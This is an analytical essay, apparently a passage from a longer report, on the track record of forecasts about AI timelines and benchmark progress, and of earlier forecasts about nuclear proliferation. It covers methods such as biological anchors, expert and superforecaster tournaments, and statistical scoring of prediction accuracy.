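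These errors make the predicted date for human-level AI harder to interpret. Human-level AI requires machines to do every task, so faster progress in mathematics brings the date forward only if mathematics would otherwise have been the last task. If the last task is something like nursing or plumbing, researchers could be decades too pessimistic about mathematics and still expect human-level AI too early.

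### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to replace opinion with a five-step calculation. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

1. Estimate how much computation the training would need, using biology as a guide. A brain might perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations over 32 years. All the brains in our evolutionary history might have used 10⁴¹. Cotra gave these two extremes 5% and 10% of the weight. She gave 65% to estimates in between, based on training a network about as powerful as a brain with current methods. Another 10% went to an estimate based on the size of the human genome, and 10% to the chance that all of these were too low.
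2. Reduce the requirement over time, because better algorithms halve it every two or three years.
3. Let the price of computation halve about every two and a half years.
4. Let spending on the largest training run reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the US economy.
5. For each year, work out how much computation the biggest spender could buy. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the share of the estimates from the first step that fall below this amount.

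Cotra's median was about 2050. While spending is still rising, the trends together give developers ten times as much effective computation roughly every two and a half years. A thousandfold error in the requirement therefore moves the date by only about eight years, which is why such an uncertain starting estimate can produce a fairly definite date. The extremes are still 17 factors of ten apart, which amounts to more than 40 years.

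In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She was now forecasting AI that could automate AI research, a lower bar than before. She had also come to think that models could learn long tasks from training on short ones, which needs far less computation. Neither change came from new facts about the brain.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the approach a trick that never works in 2021. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about what one requires from what the other requires. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had compared brains with computers and predicted human-level machines by 2010. Cotra's method is better than Moravec's because it gives most weight to how existing AI systems learn. Her forecast therefore depends less on biology than the method's name suggests,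 and more on her judgment about the weights.

Another objection is that developers need suitable data as well as computation, and may also need ideas that nobody has had yet. Cotra replies that ideas tend to follow cheap computation because researchers can try more things. This may be right on average, but we can't use it to predict whether a particular missing idea will take two years or twenty. Her model is most useful for showing which assumptions the forecast date depends on, and she changed her own date by a decade in two years.

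### What moving dates prove

If a forecaster expects to raise her probability next year, she should raise it now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow:

$$p_{\text{today}} = E[p_{\text{tomorrow}}]$$

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and expects a new study to change her estimate to either 50% or 10%. She must consider the two results equally likely. If she thinks the study will probably raise her estimate to 50%, her current estimate of 30% is too low.

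So a good forecaster's revisions should not drift in a predictable direction. She may still revise the same way several times in a row. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, three in a row will all go the same way a quarter of the time. To prove that a forecaster is drifting, we need many revisions on different questions, or a rule that predicted the direction beforehand.

Median dates make this test harder. The forecaster who gives human-level AI a 3.4% chance of arriving each year has to move her median one year later for every year that passes without it. This shift is predictable even though she has made no error. Testing the probability of arrival by a fixed year is safer.

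A forecaster can also revise too much without drifting. In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed how much movement to expect. If we square every change in a rational forecaster's probability and add them up until the question resolves, the expected total is

$$p_0(1-p_0)$$

where *p*₀ is her first forecast. Starting at 50%, this is 0.25. Somebody who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% and back again has already used up 0.36 and is no more certain than when she started. It could happen to a good forecaster once, but shouldn't happen often.

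In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for AI that can do every task has moved earlier three times, by 2, 12 and 5 years. Each year without human-level AI is a reason to push the date later, so news of progress had to be good enough to outweigh that. The 12-year shift came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them, so news is a reasonable explanation. The forecast date for AI that can do every occupation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022 before it started to move earlier. A prediction that forecasts would steadily move earlier would therefore have been right about tasks but wrong about occupations.

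Each survey also had mostly different respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey of some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance. The surveys therefore can't show whether individual researchers revise their forecasts sensibly. The next survey will probably give a date earlier than 2042, but mainly because the latest answers are almost two years old.

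On Metaculus, the forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved about a decade earlier in the spring of 2022. Between 2025 and July 2026 it moved later, to August 2028, even though AI improved rapidly in that period. The question requires a single system to pass several tests, including an old Atari game and a Turing test in the style of a defunct competition, so the date can slip because nobody has organised the tests. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and *Metaculus is not an aggregator of expert predictions*, a forum comment, objects to people citing it as expert opinion.

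The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, have changed direction more than once. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* had AI taking over AI research in 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later moved his date for AGI to around 2030. By August 2026 he gave an even chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected this milestone in 2027. They define it as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones.

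The group's forecasts haven't drifted steadily in one direction, but the latest revision depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes several other prominent people making alarming forecasts in the same few weeks. Those forecasts aren't independent confirmation, since much of the alarm came from the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers more people who changed their minds in response to that report, and many sceptics who didn't.

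### The latest dates

| Forecasters | Event | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down much | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every task | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
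| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Disagreement explains only part of the 71-year gap between the first and last rows, because the forecasts are about different events. An AI that replaces AI researchers, for example, might still be unable to fold laundry.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports a panel's forecasts for AGI, defined as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that this happens. Without that assumption, their chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%,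 half of 80%, and the date by which they would give it an even chance would be later.

The panel is forecasting its own future opinion. In another question, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress had been closest to a "rapid" scenario. Discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* led the institute to correct a report that had presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two are different because a forecaster could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario while also being sure that those members will be wrong.

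Researchers also disagree about whether AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough.

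## How well did forecasters foresee the AI progress of the past decade?

We can check past forecasts of AI test scores, company revenues and other outcomes that are now known, but not yet a forecast that machines will do every task by 2042. Most of the forecasts we can check covered only one to three years. They are still relevant to longer forecasts, because someone who misjudges the next two years of progress will carry that error into the later years of a ten-year forecast.

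### From 7% to 50% in a day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. Between 60 and 70 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted the best score that any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests. Another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high school to professional level. These are the results for the first year:

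| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, the ranges that should contain nine results in ten. With four independent questions, two or more results would fall outside a well-calibrated forecaster's intervals only about 5% of the time.

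The MATH forecast was far too low. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, so the forecasters expected a gain of about 6 points, but the actual gain was 43. They hadn't expected a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a 25% chance that it would be higher than the score Google's Minerva model reached in 2022.

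Google happened to publish Minerva's score on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic if the question had closed a day earlier. But the timing doesn't explain why the later forecasts were too low. The forecast for June 2023 was 21%, and the best score by then was 69.6%.

The contest also had weaknesses. The average payout was about $20 a question, and Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider range might have saved his MMLU forecast but almost certainly not his MATH forecast.

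Forecasters did better the following year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, compared forecasts made in summer 2022, including his own. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already give about 74%. He warns that his good result rests on only two questions.

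### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions about AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war over periods from under three years to more than thirty. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, while other accounts count 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

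The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they joined mixed teams, and in the fourth they read another team's arguments before giving their final answers. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. However, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

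By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for the world's best high-school students.

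| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but neither group did well. A forecast of 8.6% for the Olympiad result earns a Brier score of 0.84, and a forecast of 2.3% earns 0.95. Both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% earns.

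Some superforecasters seem to have missed recent news. Steinhardt found that in the first stage they gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, even though Minerva had already scored 50% when they made the forecast. They raised their forecasts a lot by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's earlier contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", but both groups' final forecasts were still too low.

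The experts may have been more accurate than the superforecasters on AI because they were more optimistic about the technologies they worked on, rather than because they understood the subject better. Climate experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

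Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse. Their typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat "nothing changes", but no evidence that it beat "the trend continues".

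Taking the median of several forecasts helps when people err in different directions. Suppose the right answer is 50 and three people say 30, 45 and 70. They are wrong by 15 on average, but their median is wrong by only 5. If they instead say 10, 15 and 25, they are wrong by 33 on average and their median is wrong by 35, so taking the median doesn't help. The AI forecasts were more like the second case, because most people's errors were in the same direction.

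### An expert panel falls behind

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects new forecasts every month over three years. It had 339 experts when Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) described it in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Most of its forecasts implied much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

Some of those forecasts proved too low. In late 2025 the panel predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

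The gain in ability may have been smaller than the gain in score. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but three different problems between them. With so few problems, 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast of the score was clearly wrong, but the score is weak evidence of how much the models had improved.

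In another survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest task horizon any model would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The longest horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That was higher than the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

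The panel's numbers are almost exactly what the older trend would have given. A horizon of 1.5 hours that doubles every seven months reaches about 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every four months, which METR and others thought was closer to the recent pace, it reaches about 6.4 hours. The forecasters may not have done this calculation, but their answers imply they expected progress to slow from its recent pace.

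The panel also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved maths problems. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of these problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If mathematicians confirm that the problem has been solved, that would suggest the panel expected the event too late, but it wouldn't show that 60% was too low, since the forecast covered any time up to 2040.

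### A survey that was nearly right

The website AI Digest ran a public survey of 421 people on what would happen in AI during 2025. Most participants followed AI Digest, and half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, so they were much more bullish than most AI researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results. The last column shows how many of the participants' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

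| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
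| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

(The OSWorld share may be out of date, because Epoch AI later corrected the outcome from 66.3%.)

On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was much closer to the outcome than a forecast of no change would have been. Even on Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, a forecast of no change would have been 47 points too low. The participants' ranges were also about the right width, since an average of 77% contained the outcome across the seven questions, close to the intended 80%. However, only about a third of participants gave valid ranges.

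Some of this accuracy was luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were too low, and those made after it were slightly too high. These errors cancelled out, so the combined median of 40% was almost exactly right.

The SWE-bench forecast may have been too high because of faults in the benchmark. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, OpenAI later audited 138 that its models often failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

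Ajeya Cotra, who had made the biological anchors forecast, came third in the survey. In January 2026 she made new predictions for the coming year. Despite that result, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her forecast of the 50% task horizon already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

### Scenarios graded by their authors

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. They included many specific predictions so that they could later estimate how fast the world was moving relative to their scenario and adjust their forecasts. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that the quantities predicted for 2025 had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

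The 65% depends on how the authors averaged the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. The authors didn't want these to dominate the result, so they first averaged the predictions within each category and then averaged the categories. A simple average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Their method gives their own scenario the lowest of the three figures, which is some reassurance that they weren't trying to make it look good.

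METR's 80% task horizon grew at 66% of the pace shown on the forecast's published graph. But that graph contained an error, and the horizon grew at 104% of the pace the graph should have shown under the forecast's model. The fairer grade for the published forecast is 66%, because readers in 2025 saw only the mistaken graph, while 104% is the better grade for the model.

Predictions without numbers are easier to grade generously. The authors admit that some of their statements about how companies train AI were already true when they wrote them. They had imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now think the real lead was zero to two months. An outside reader, in *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), thought that events were only about a month behind the scenario in autumn 2025. A one-month delay after six months would mean that events were moving at just over 80%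 of the scenario's pace.

By 2026 the scenario was too fast on task horizons and too slow on revenue. To keep to its pace, the 80% task horizon would have to reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year, nearly 40 times the horizon METR measured in May. The scenario also had the leading company earning $55 billion a year by 2026, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already passed this by the end of July.

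Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that "He got it all right", then lists some exceptions. He expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda, which didn't happen.

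The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped to write *AI 2027* and praised the old scenario while introducing the new one, so his list of exceptions is useful but isn't an independent assessment. There is also a selection problem, because if a hundred people had written scenarios in 2021, the most accurate would probably look impressive even if none of the writers had much skill, and it would be the one people still read in 2025. As with Kahn and Wiener's list, there is no record of what other well-informed people expected at the time.

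The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has a longer record of grading its own predictions. Its *Predictions* (2026) counts 31 successes, 8 partial successes and 20 failures among 59 predictions from 2018 to 2024. The ten predictions for the following year did worse, with 2 successes, 5 partial successes and 3 failures. The report argues that 50% is the wrong standard because most of the predictions were about unusual events. That is fair, but readers can't judge how good the record is without an estimate of how unusual each event was.

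### A sceptic's predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought people expected too much from AI. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In his first scorecard (Brooks, 2019), green means a prediction was right, red that he was too pessimistic, and blue that he was too optimistic. After one year he had five greens and no failures.

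A perfect score in the first year was easy to get because most of his predictions took the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction can fail only if the event happens early, so someone who always predicted no change would also have a nearly perfect score at first. Only five of his 14 predictions about AI gave a year by which something had to happen. One of those was that academics would be discussing the limits of current methods by 2017, a year that was already over when he published the prediction.

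"No earlier than" predictions also carry no penalty for being too optimistic. If Brooks predicts that something will come no earlier than 2025 and it comes in 2060, he was right, but he gave readers little idea when to expect it. He noticed this problem and reserved a paler blue for predictions he had marked green that still hadn't come true years later.

Brooks's clearest apparent error was about driverless taxis. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with freely chosen pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo was offering a very similar service in San Francisco by 2024. Brooks had excluded services in which a person operates the car remotely, but Waymo's remote staff only advise its cars sometimes and don't drive them, so he was probably at least eight years too pessimistic. He was right that driverless taxis would not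 be operating in ten major cities before 2025.

Another prediction was that no chatbot demonstrated before 2023 would remember long-term context and avoid obvious repetition. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was much better at conversation than earlier chatbots, but it couldn't remember anything from one conversation to the next, so a judge could reasonably call the prediction right or wrong.

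### Do the errors run one way?

Forecasts of benchmark scores have mostly been too low. This was true of three of the four results in Steinhardt's first contest, all four AI outcomes in the XPT and both LEAP forecasts above. The AI Digest forecasts were much closer: two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench, predicting a score of 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

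The timing of the questions explains part of this pattern. A new benchmark usually starts with low scores, because researchers want a test that current models fail. When the best MATH score was 7%, a forecast of 13% could be too high by at most 13 points but too low by as much as 87. When scores are above 70%, as on SWE-bench, a high forecast can easily be too high. A forecaster whose view of AI never changed could therefore seem too pessimistic about new benchmarks and too optimistic about old ones.

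Forecasters' errors also depended on what the test measured. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 were too pessimistic about the Putnam competition but too optimistic about folding laundry, and Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about recognising altered images. Forecasters have underestimated progress in language and mathematics far more consistently than progress in AI as a whole.

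Revenue forecasts were also too low. The AI Digest participants expected $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Tripling from the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. *AI 2027* did better, predicting $18 billion for the leading company when OpenAI reached about $20 billion. But it expected the leading company to be worth $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October.

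Forecasts of AI's wider effects have more often been too high than too low. The AI Digest participants expected public concern about technology to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Astral Codex Ten's list of Kokotajlo's mistakes includes his prediction of propaganda that did not appear. On adoption, *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to find many users in 2025, while Brooks was too pessimistic about the first driverless taxis. These two cases are too few to show whether forecasts of adoption are usually too high or too low.

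*AI 2027* also overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explained that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because METR hadn't yet published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. By the end of 2025, the speed-up was about what the authors had estimated for the start of the year. One of them said in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that lowering the early-2025 estimate is the main reason for the scenario's low grade on research speed.

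That grade may also have been premature. The scenario predicted that AI would make this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That is a different measure, but it makes the prediction look much better than it did in January.

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities are harder to fit into the pattern. Participants in the AI Digest survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its models during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Many participants had underestimated how much a model could help people without much training to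 make a weapon. But they were also predicting a company's decisions, and OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, before forecasts for it could be scored.

### Many questions, few surprises

This record contains dozens of questions but far fewer independent tests of forecasters. The same improvements in language models raised scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY and helped models reach gold level at the Olympiad. A forecaster who didn't expect those improvements would be wrong on all four. MATH and MMLU were also in both Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, so the two studies partly tested forecasts of the same progress.

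Statisticians can estimate how much information correlated questions provide. If there are *n* questions and the errors on any two have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent questions:

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If forecast errors have a correlation of 0.7, five questions provide only as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, and even a hundred provide only as much as 1.4. Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI benchmarks, but it is probably high. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey tend to rise together, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

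Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this problem. The AI Digest survey collected 149 valid ranges for RE-Bench, but there was only one RE-Bench result. If that result had been a little higher or lower, many of those ranges would have gone from right to wrong at once.

The correlation also weakens the case for trusting AI experts more than superforecasters. The experts gave each of the four XPT outcomes 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four came from a single surprise, the ratio would be only about 3 to 1. For anyone choosing between experts and superforecasters in general, the experts' larger errors on climate technology could easily outweigh that smaller advantage.

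Questions on different subjects are more informative, because one advance in AI is less likely to decide them all. The XPT's next group of questions resolves in 2030, about eight years after the forecasts. They cover spending on research, the share of people in work and the size of the software industry. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. This question can support the experts far more strongly than the superforecasters, because the experts gave a yes nine times as much probability as the superforecasters did, while the superforecasters gave a no only about 1.1 times as much as the experts did.

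## How well did experts foresee the spread of nuclear weapons?

Forecasts of how nuclear weapons would spread go back much further than the AI forecasts we can score, and many looked ten or more years ahead. President Kennedy gave the most famous one at a press conference in March 1963. He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless negotiations for a nuclear test ban succeeded. He thought a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons". Four countries had them at the time, and sixty years later nine did.

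*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution history of nuclear forecasts, reports Kennedy's remark as a prediction of 15 to 25 new nuclear states. Kennedy made a weaker claim, that this could be the total number of nuclear states if the talks failed. Other people made equally gloomy forecasts without those qualifications. Yusuf found that most forecasters expected too much proliferation, and that independent experts were further off than intelligence agencies.

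| Forecast | Countries named | Countries that built a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| National Planning Association, 1960 | 26 with at least some of the means to build one | 4 (France, China, India, South Africa) |
| Robert McNamara, US defence secretary, 1963 | 8 that might do so within ten years | 2 in time (China, Israel) and 2 later (India, South Africa) |
| US intelligence, 1966 | 1 that could do so within several years (India) | 1 (India exploded a device in 1974) |
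| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 24 that might do so between 1975 and 1995 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| CIA, 1975 | 10 with the potential and the incentives | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

(South Africa later dismantled its bombs, so it isn't one of the nine.)

Yusuf blames many of the early errors on forecasters who focused on which countries could build a bomb rather than which ones wanted to. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Only four countries had made them by then, a tiny sample for a general rule. Canada was arguably already an exception, since Beaton and a co-author judged in 1962 that it had been able to build a bomb since 1957.

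McNamara's list made it look as though far more countries would build nuclear weapons than did, but his ratings of their motivation identified fairly well which ones would. He rated China's motivation as high, Israel's and Egypt's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and everyone else's as low or unclear. China tested a bomb in 1964, and Israel probably had one by 1967. Using his ratings to rank the eight countries and Egypt by their chance of building a weapon within ten years gives an AUC of 0.96.

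Yusuf points out that every country that built a weapon had appeared on at least one list of suspected proliferators. This is a modest achievement because the lists were so long, and even the longest one in the table left out Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

### Dates and dominoes

Forecasters sometimes expected countries that were building a bomb to take longer than they did. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1960 US analysts expected a Chinese test between 1962 and 1964, which was right. Two years later they thought the test might come several years after 1963, because Soviet help had slowed. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium.

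These cases may explain why an article on Good Authority seems to contradict Yusuf. The article calls the exaggeration of Iraq's weapons in 2003 a major exception and says that US intelligence has more typically underestimated other countries' nuclear potential. Both views can be true, because most of the errors are false alarms if we count every country that analysts suspected, but there are many underestimates among the countries with serious programmes.

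In the 1970s forecasters began to expect chain reactions, in which each new nuclear state would push its neighbours to follow. In 1977 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt described five possible chains. One ran from India through Pakistan, Iran and Saudi Arabia to Libya and Israel, and another from Argentina to Venezuela. By 2023 Pakistan had followed India, but the reaction had gone no further. None of the five chains included North Korea.

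A long chain of events is unlikely even when each step is plausible. If each of four countries has a 50% chance of following the one before it, the chance that all four will do so is about 6%. A forecaster who describes the whole chain may easily give it a much higher probability, because each step sounds reasonable.

### US analysts got better

Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored 199 judgments about other countries' nuclear intentions in US intelligence estimates from 1957 to 1966. Predictions usually had a time limit of ten years. Close to 80% of the judgments were correct, but accuracy rose sharply between 1957 and 1960. According to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, 39% were correct in 1957, 56% in 1958, 92% in 1960, and above 80% in both 1961 and 1963.

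The counts in the appendix give a Brier score of 0.38 for 1957–58 and 0.12 for 1960–66. The first score is much worse than analysts would have got by always saying 50%. In the first period, they made 14 statements with certainty, and six were true. In the second, 29 out of 31 were true. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. At least twice in the 1950s, analysts wrongly thought that Belgium, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Sweden and West Germany each meant to build a bomb.

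Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. In 1958 the intelligence agencies chose certain countries for closer study, and their forecasts improved mainly for those countries. The Brier score for them fell from 0.52 to 0.07, while the improvement for other countries was small enough to be due to chance. New spy satellites are a less likely explanation, because they mainly photographed nuclear sites in countries such as China and India, while the forecasts improved most for American allies. Kennedy's interest in proliferation came too late to explain a change that had happened by 1960.

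Learning is a plausible explanation, but the 156 judgments from the 1960s provide much less evidence than 156 independent judgments would, because analysts assessed the same countries repeatedly. Across the whole period, they made 20 judgments about West Germany, 20 about Japan and 18 about India. Once they had correctly decided that West Germany would not build a bomb, they could repeat that answer in each new estimate and be right every time.

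The analysts' success also seems to conflict with McNamara's 1963 list, which an intelligence estimate repeated later that year. The wording probably explains this. McNamara said that eight new nuclear powers *might* emerge, and Miller left out another 54 judgments that used words such as "could" or "might" because no outcome could prove them wrong. Readers of the estimates still saw those warnings, however, and may well have remembered them better than the accurate predictions.

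### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Kennedy's "unless" makes his forecast hard to judge. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban five months later, and countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. If these treaties held back proliferation, he may have been right about what would have happened without them.

Miller considers American efforts to restrain proliferation after 1980 a great success, according to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*. The French strategist François Heisbourg, however, argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that governments never treated stopping the spread as an overriding aim.

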